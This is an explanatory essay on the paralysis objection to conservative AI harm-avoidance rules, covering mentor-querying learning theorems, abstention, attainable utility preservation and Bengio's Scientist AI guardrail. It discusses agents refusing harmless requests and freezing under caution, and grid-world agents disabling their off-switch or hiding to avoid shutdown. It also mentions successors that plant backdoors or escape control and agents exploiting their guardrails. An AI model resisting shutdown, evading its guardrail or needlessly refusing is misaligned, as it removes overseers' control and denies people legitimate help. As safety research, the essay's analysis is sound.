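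To prove it, Plaut, Zhu and Russell divide the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that the agent can't use an answer in one section to work out the others. The correct action is always completely safe, and the wrong one carries a tiny risk. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It then gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections, and in those it is wrong about half the time. With the steepest payoffs the proof allows, an average mistake carries a risk of one in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000.

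This fits the earlier counting argument. With 10,000 independent sections there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible mentors. Each answer rules out half of those that remain, so the agent needs 10,000 answers. In the theorem, the number of sections grows with $T$, so the agent always has more to learn than it has asked about.

### When the questions can die away

The same paper proves that the regret and the rate of asking can both go to zero under two further conditions.

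One is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class has VC dimension $d$ if $d$ is the largest number of situations for which its policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are smooth, meaning that they can't be concentrated too heavily on a few difficult cases. If an opponent can choose each situation exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the opponent can force.

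The other condition is local generalisation. If the mentor's action in one situation is safe, then it is nearly as safe in similar situations:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two situations and $L$ is a constant that limits how fast the risk can change between them. The agent uses a standard learning method to guess what the mentor would do. Before acting on the guess, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how much risk each mistake adds.

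The gas main violates this condition, because digging on top of it is fatal but digging a hand's breadth to one side is fine. Theories of harm with sharp boundaries also violate it, such as one on which a trench is harmless up to the edge of a neighbour's land and a serious wrong beyond it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replies to a similar worry about X-rays. It argues that if the risk of cancer jumped once a spot was larger than 3 millimetres, then spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would not be similar, and a good description of the situation would put them far apart. That is fair, but someone has to know about the jump to describe the situation well, or at least to build a detector that treats the two spots as different.

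The agent never observes the payoffs, so they can't affect what it does. The positive theorem's guarantee therefore holds at once for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The agent thus avoids harm nearly as well as the mentor under every theory of harm whose payoff function meets this condition, without working out which theory is true. This is very close to what the conservative rule was meant to achieve, and it doesn't cause paralysis.

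This is possible because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. If T3 is true and the mentor repairs the pipes, the mentor has a 0.25 chance of doing harm, and an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge this, and think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they think it may be better to avoid the application.

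### Actions that can't be undone

The 2025 paper extends the result to worlds where actions affect which situations arise later, sometimes permanently. It illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward. The agent cannot tell which is which from anything it observes beforehand, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without help.

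Plaut and colleagues prove, under much the same conditions as before, that when an agent can ask a mentor for help, its total reward falls behind the mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than $T$. The number of questions it asks also grows more slowly than $T$. The agent can start with no knowledge of its world and never gets a second attempt. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for worlds with infinitely many states and irreversible actions.

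However, if it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is nearly in proportion to $T$ when $n$ is large. The table shows this growth, leaving out the other factors in the bound.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of the first million steps spent asking | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
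| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are upper bounds, so a real agent might ask much less. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are barely better than asking at a steady rate when $n$ is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The bounds are weak partly because the agent learns only from its own questions, which have to cover the whole space of situations. Examples collected beforehand could improve the bounds a lot. The algorithm also relies on a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones, and nobody has built one.

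### Kosoy's advisor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already proved a regret bound for an agent that can fall into traps and may occasionally delegate an action to an advisor. The analysis covers finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. With finitely many states, the agent can in principle ask about every one, so it doesn't need a measure of similarity and avoids the bad exponents in the table. But according to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy's bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and the method has to compute a posterior, which is feasible only under strong assumptions such as a finite list of hypotheses.

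Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre advisor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the advisor has to avoid catastrophic actions and take a nearly optimal action with some positive probability. Its other actions can be useless as long as they are harmless. The agent sees the rewards, learns which of the advisor's actions work best and ends up close to the optimum, whereas the guarantees by Plaut and his co-authors only bring the agent close to the mentor's performance. How long this takes depends partly on the advisor, and *more precise regret bound for drl* states this dependence explicitly. An advisor who takes the right action one time in a hundred has to act about a hundred times, on average, before the agent sees that action once.

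The advisor needs to know what the agent should not do, but it hardly needs to know what is best, since the agent can safely find that out once it knows where the traps are. For the paralysis objection, though, the hard part is knowing what not to do.

### What the mentor has to know

Asking for help is a good answer to the first half of the dilemma, that a broad set of theories blocks every useful action. An agent with a competent mentor can keep a very broad set, because when a theory vetoes an action, the agent asks the mentor instead of refusing. Asking doesn't really answer the second half, that somebody must already know what harm is, because the mentor now needs that knowledge instead of the agent.

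The move still makes the task easier. The mentor only has to act correctly in the cases that come up, and doesn't have to explain why. A good plumber can repair a pipe without flooding the street, even with no theory of harm. A mentor who acts also needs less insight than one who inspects the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the sequence is too complicated for the supervisor to carry out by accident. Their mentor demonstrates actions instead of inspecting plans.

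But a mentor can't pass on knowledge that nobody has. Plumbers laid lead pipes for centuries. If one of them had been the village's mentor, the agent would have learned to lay lead pipes too. People would have gone on drinking the lead, even though the agent had a precedent for every action and no regret relative to the mentor.

Asking a mentor also can't rule out the theory that harm occurs whenever a human wouldn't understand what is going on. To refute it, the mentor would have to approve an action that people don't understand, and an honest mentor has no basis for doing so. Demonstrations don't help either, since people can't demonstrate what they can't do. Asking can therefore let an agent perform as well as a good human, and somewhat better where it can see for itself which permitted actions work best, but it doesn't let the agent do work that no human can judge.

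The mathematics also understates the drawbacks of asking. In these models the mentor replies before anything else happens, but the village goes on drinking bad water until someone answers, and an agent driving a car may have less than a second. Questions can also pile up. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and asks about 1 per cent of them, the mentor gets 100 questions, which take more than eight hours to answer at five minutes each. A tired mentor may start approving everything, and in the simple scheme each careless approval could remove the true theory.

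The agent may also have nobody to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that supervising every deployed AI system may become impractical as their number grows, and they study an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always has a reward of zero, while acting has a reward of at most 1 and no limit on losses. At the start, the agent knows only that acting is beneficial in one fully familiar situation, and the reward for acting changes gradually as situations become less familiar. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around that situation, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average loss compared with the best possible choices goes to zero.

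If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can do this. Suppose the situations lie at a distance equal to the number of rounds, $T$. If acting is good there, an agent that never tries it loses one unit per round, or $T$ in all. If acting is bad, a single attempt can lose about $LT$, where $L$ is how fast the reward can fall with distance. Abstaining reveals nothing about what would have happened, so the agent can't find out which case it is in without taking the risk. Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should then abstain every time, which is acceptable in their model because abstaining is always safe. In the village, abstaining isn't always safe, so an agent with no mentor and no familiar case to start from still faces the original problem.

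## Is an agent that often refuses still useful, and will it stay cautious?

If nobody can settle the agent's doubts, its designers could accept that it will often refuse. One AI safety researcher takes roughly this view in a series of online posts about AI systems that learn somewhat as brains do. The researcher imagines a highly capable AI that drops any plan for which its learned concepts seem to break down. It may do nothing, because every plan looks too uncertain or risky. The researcher counts that as a failure but not a dangerous one, unless people have foolishly put the AI in charge of an emergency, such as a burning aeroplane. A first generation of AIs that sometimes freeze could still invent new technology and, in particular, design a better and safer second generation.

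Anyone who replies this way concedes a lot to the paralysis objection, accepting that the rule may block most useful actions and claiming only that the rest are worth having. That claim holds only if some valuable tasks are safe under every plausible theory of harm and people can manage without the agent in an emergency.

### What could a hesitant agent do?

Research looks like a good candidate because much of it is thinking and calculating. Suppose the village's designers exempt waiting from the rule, and the agent designs a lining that people can pull through the old pipes without digging. The design work itself injures nobody, overrides nobody's agreement and leaves the riverbank alone, so it complies with the rule under all three theories.

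But the agent's designers have to decide whether it should count what people do with its answers. Suppose the villagers ask for a plan for an ordinary repair and have a 90 per cent chance of following it. If the agent counts the consequences, the plan has a 0.9 × 0.25 ≈ 0.23 probability of harm under T3 (lasting change), and the rule forbids giving the plan for the same reason it forbids the repair itself. If the agent ignores them, the rule allows it to give the villagers the plan, but also allows it to give someone a recipe for a bomb.

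A capable research agent can't really ignore possible harms. In a discussion of the researcher's posts, participants considered somebody who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The AI might know that the design would also help people make bombs, but not mention it because nobody asked. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* has a similar example, in which somebody asks how to cure cancer and the answer includes building an AI agent to do it.

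So research passes most easily when its results are hard to misuse, such as checking the proof of a theorem or looking for mistakes in the plans for a bridge. That could still be worth a great deal. Designing better successors is a much less convincing example, because few kinds of research have larger or less predictable consequences. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called using an untrusted AI system to design the next generation "the most crazy, dangerous bet", since it could plant backdoors in code that people can't fully read. He does want to use AI for this work eventually, if people have good reason to trust the system. But the conservative rule would let an agent build a successor only if the successor was safe under every plausible theory, and a theory on which the successor escapes human control seems at least as plausible as T3.

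Even if people never let the agent fly aeroplanes, they can come to depend on it through its research. If it designs a vaccine that no human fully understands, doctors will want its advice the same day that patients fall ill after the injection.

### Why the threshold might not last

The researcher who gave the aeroplane example also has a worry about this reply. If the AI is always paralysed, its programmers will presumably turn its caution down gradually until it starts doing useful things. It's unclear whether the remaining caution would be enough to keep people safe.

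This is a worry about how developers choose the threshold. For each task, there is a lowest threshold at which the agent can do anything useful,

$$t = \min_{a \in U}\ \max_{\tau \in S} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau),$$

where $U$ is the set of useful actions and $S$ the plausible set. In the village $t$ is 0.25, the worst case for pipe repair. A developer who raises the threshold until the agent works is finding $t$, and $t$ depends on which tasks people want done, not on how much risk they are willing to accept.

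If an agent has a single risk threshold and must complete every task, the threshold has to be high enough for the hardest ones. Suppose it has 100 tasks, of which 60 need a threshold of at least 0.02, 30 need 0.10 and ten need 0.25. At 0.05, it completes only 60. Completing all 100 requires a threshold of 0.25, but the agent may then take risks that high in the first 60 tasks, although much safer actions are available. The developer can prevent this by making the agent choose the least risky useful action, or by setting a separate threshold for each kind of task.

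Raising the threshold is also only one way to get the pipes repaired. The developer could drop improbable theories, using the cutoff $\alpha$ from the theorem by Bengio and colleagues. Or the developer could replace the worst case with a mixture of the worst case and the average. (The researcher describes a continuum of this sort, from letting the most negative consideration decide to letting the most positive one decide.)

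| What the developer changes | When repair passes | Highest real risk of an allowed action if T3 is true |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | at 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The cutoff $\alpha$, with the threshold still at 0.05 | above 0.10 | no limit |
| The weight of the average in the mixture, with the threshold still at 0.05 | at 98% | about 0.42 |

Raising the threshold is the most transparent of these changes, because anyone who reads the new number can see that the agent now takes bigger risks. The other two leave the official threshold at 0.05. The mixture also doesn't improve anything in the village until the average has nearly all the weight. A developer who gave the average 50 per cent of the weight would have weakened the protection and still have an idle agent, and would probably then increase the weight further.

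Developers also notice the work lost to caution much sooner than the accidents caused by relaxing it. Suppose a change lets the agent do twice as much work but raises the chance of a serious accident from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 per task. The agent would still have about a 61 per cent chance of completing 500 tasks without a serious accident. Most developers who made this change would therefore have seen only the benefit by that point, and might reasonably feel encouraged to make another.

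Developers of language models already face a milder form of this pressure. A chatbot can refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, for example when somebody asks how to kill a process on a computer. If a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and refuses 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it wrongly refuses about 10,000 requests a day, even if it also stops every dangerous one. Nearly all the complaints will therefore be calls for less caution, whether or not stopping the 100 dangerous requests matters more. To keep track of this, a developer has to measure both the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refuses and the share of harmful ones that it answers.

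But these models don't follow the conservative rule. Training makes them tend to refuse certain kinds of request, but their answers don't have to be harmless under every theory on a list. Their error rates can show how hard it is to reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, and which kind developers are under more pressure to reduce, but not whether a broad set of theories of harm blocks every useful action.

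### Guarding only against lost options

Designers could also keep an agent useful by asking it to be careful about fewer things. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it would be able to achieve later. They treat design as a series of rounds in which designers write a reward function, see what the agent does and correct the function if it was wrong. Little is lost if a factory robot goes to the wrong place before the designers correct it, but if it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late to prevent the damage.

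The agent therefore tries to preserve its ability to pursue other goals, since the correct goal may be among them or resemble them. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect if it took the action $a$ in the state $s$ and then did its best at goal $i$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

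$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for its actual task and $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is.

This penalty adds up effects on many goals, so no single goal can block an action. Suppose there are 30 auxiliary goals, all equally achievable, and an action ruins only one of them. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the value used in most of the experiments, the penalty is 0.67/30, or about 0.02, while finishing the task earns a reward of 1. If only one of the 30 goals depended on an untouched riverbank, the village's agent would still repair the pipes.

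The formula uses absolute changes, so it also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects people to switch it off. Hiding in the factory would let it achieve more later, and a penalty that covered only losses would not apply to hiding. They also compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of with a world in which the agent never acted. Under the second comparison, a robot assigned to rescue a vase from the rubbish could collect its reward and then throw the vase away, because that would restore the world in which it never acted.

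They tested the method in five small grid worlds. In four of them the agent had to reach a goal without causing a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could move it
- bumping into a person who was walking up and down
- disabling its own off-switch
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

In the fifth test, the agent had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then leave it alone. It would score 1 point for completing the task and lose 2 for causing the side effect, but it could not observe the penalty. Turner and colleagues report that agents using the method generally completed their tasks and avoided side effects without being told what counted as one. Five random auxiliary goals could be enough to achieve this.

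The version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test, and a calculation in the paper explains why. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 per step, and the agent discounts each further step by 0.4 per cent. If it disables the switch now, it expects a total of 250. If it does nothing now and disables the switch at the next step, it expects 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, even though people would turn the agent off if it left the switch alone. A version that can predict several steps ahead can compare disabling the switch with being off, which makes the penalty much larger.

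In these experiments, the agent is paralysed when $\lambda$ is above 1 and never finishes by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses all its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, and the fraction in the formula equals 1. Its net reward is then $1 - \lambda$, which is negative. In the crate world, small values of $\lambda$ led to side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can lower $\lambda$ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

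The other researcher worries about this same procedure. It works well if some range of settings makes the agent both useful and safe, because a designer who starts from the cautious end reaches that range before the dangerous one. If there is no such range, the agent goes straight from idle to dangerous, and the designer sees only that it has started to work. Experimenters in a grid world count the side effects that the agent can't see, but designers working outside one may not see them either.

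The method also leaves out many harms. It measures what the agent will be able to do, which can stay the same while people suffer. Treating the village's water against the villagers' wishes is a harm under T2 (overriding agreement), but the agent can stop the treatment at any time, so its options hardly change. Pain that leaves no lasting damage may not reduce the agent's options either. The method can avoid the argument between theories of harm because it measures options instead, but for the same reason the agent needs some other protection against harms that don't close off any options.

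*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to improve on the fixed value of $\lambda$. It allows other scores in place of the $Q_i$ and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is working, in a way that limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A simple rule of this general type is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(e_t - \varepsilon),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after an undesirable outcome and 0 otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is the rate that the designers will tolerate and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. Adding up $T$ steps gives

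$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta T}.$$

As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and the rate of undesirable outcomes converges to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 1$, one undesirable outcome raises $\lambda$ by 0.99, and the next 99 good ones lower it by the same amount.

With a rule like this, the agent becomes less cautious only while things go well, however impatient its developers are. This helps with harms that are frequent, visible and small enough to survive. It doesn't help with a catastrophe that happens only once, because $\lambda$ keeps falling until it happens. If doing nothing also leads to bad outcomes, as in the village, more caution may never bring their rate down. The rule also still requires someone to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

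### Scientist AI

Bengio's larger project, Scientist AI, narrows the problem by separating understanding from action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system in which one part produces theories that explain the data and another uses those theories to answer questions. Neither part pursues goals in the world. The paper argues that such a system could do much of the work of science, including choosing informative experiments, and could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems.

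The guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety instruction, and rejects the action if this probability is above a threshold. Taken literally, this is even stricter than the conservative rule. If an instruction has 20 plausible interpretations and an action has a 3 per cent chance of violating each, the action passes a 5 per cent threshold under every interpretation taken separately. But if the chances are independent, the action has a 46 per cent chance of violating at least one interpretation, so the guardrail rejects it.

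The paper suggests that when the guardrail rejects an action, a simpler AI with narrower powers could take over, or the guardrail could point to the safest option or defer to people. The paper also notes that most research stays within one field, so systems with specialised knowledge might be enough for now. These measures help when there is an acceptable substitute, but the village's agent still has to find one.

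By the 2026 interview, Bengio was planning to turn the same system into an agent. Its core is a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. To choose an action, the system uses this network to estimate the probability that the action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. To check the action, it uses the same network to estimate the probability of harm. Bengio wants to train the network for both uses together, because a separately trained agent could learn to find the cases that its guardrail gets wrong. The network also estimates how reliable its own answers are, so the system can reject a question if the answer is too uncertain.

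Bengio argues that with the right training, the chance that the system pursues a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord is vanishingly small. This guarantee covers hidden goals and deception, but not people misusing the system. It also doesn't cover an agent that repairs the pipes because it misjudges how much the scar matters, since that agent has no hidden goal. Preventing such ordinary harms still depends on the guardrail's estimate and threshold.

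His account of the guardrail suggests that it would refuse quite often. If an instruction about harm has several interpretations, he says, the estimated probability moves away from 0 and 1, "which means probably the request will be rejected". A single reading that predicts certain harm is enough to block an action if its weight is above the threshold. For a dangerous action, ambiguity might lower the probability from 1 to 0.9, and the guardrail would still reject it. So at low thresholds, ambiguity about harm reduces the system's usefulness somewhat and its safety very little.

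Wiblin raised a version of the paralysis objection when he asked whether the system might answer "I don't know" all the time in fields such as psychology, where it has few established facts to learn from. Bengio replied that it would give a probability and a margin of error, and that on serious safety questions he would rather have an honest "I don't know" than the excessive confidence of current models. This is a good answer to the worry that the system would mislead people, but it leaves open how often the system would be sure enough to act. Much of what matters about harm falls within the fields where Bengio expects the system to be least certain.

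Bengio calls the threshold "a normative choice" that society should make according to the kind of harm involved. Taking that choice away from developers would remove the most direct pressure to loosen the threshold. But he says in the same interview that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear helping their rivals. That fear might well lead them to loosen the threshold for developers.

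*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also expects competition to be a problem, but because the AI would be too weak rather than because it would refuse. An AI that can't act can't run experiments, and without experiments it will often be unable to tell causes from correlations. Laboratories that let their systems explore would then stay ahead. Bengio answers that the system can propose experiments according to how much it would learn from them, and the guardrail can reject the harmful ones. This answers the objection only if the guardrail allows enough experiments, and in the exploding bandit the most cautious guardrails stopped the agent from collecting the evidence it needed.

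Bengio expects his system to be at least as capable as its rivals, because it will reason better. Nobody has built it at full scale, and even small tests of whether caution makes a model less capable may be hard to interpret. His team wants to fine-tune existing models for honesty and check that they remain capable. It has already found that most freely available models score lower on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. A developer who saw such a drop could easily blame the new caution and remove it.

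The pressure to make an agent less cautious should be weakest where a mistake does far more harm than a refusal. Wiblin suggested banking and the military as early markets for a safer but less capable system, and Bengio agreed. Banking fits the reply about partial paralysis fairly well, because a bank can usually hold a suspicious payment until somebody checks it. Much military work is closer to the case of the burning aeroplane, where waiting can itself do harm.
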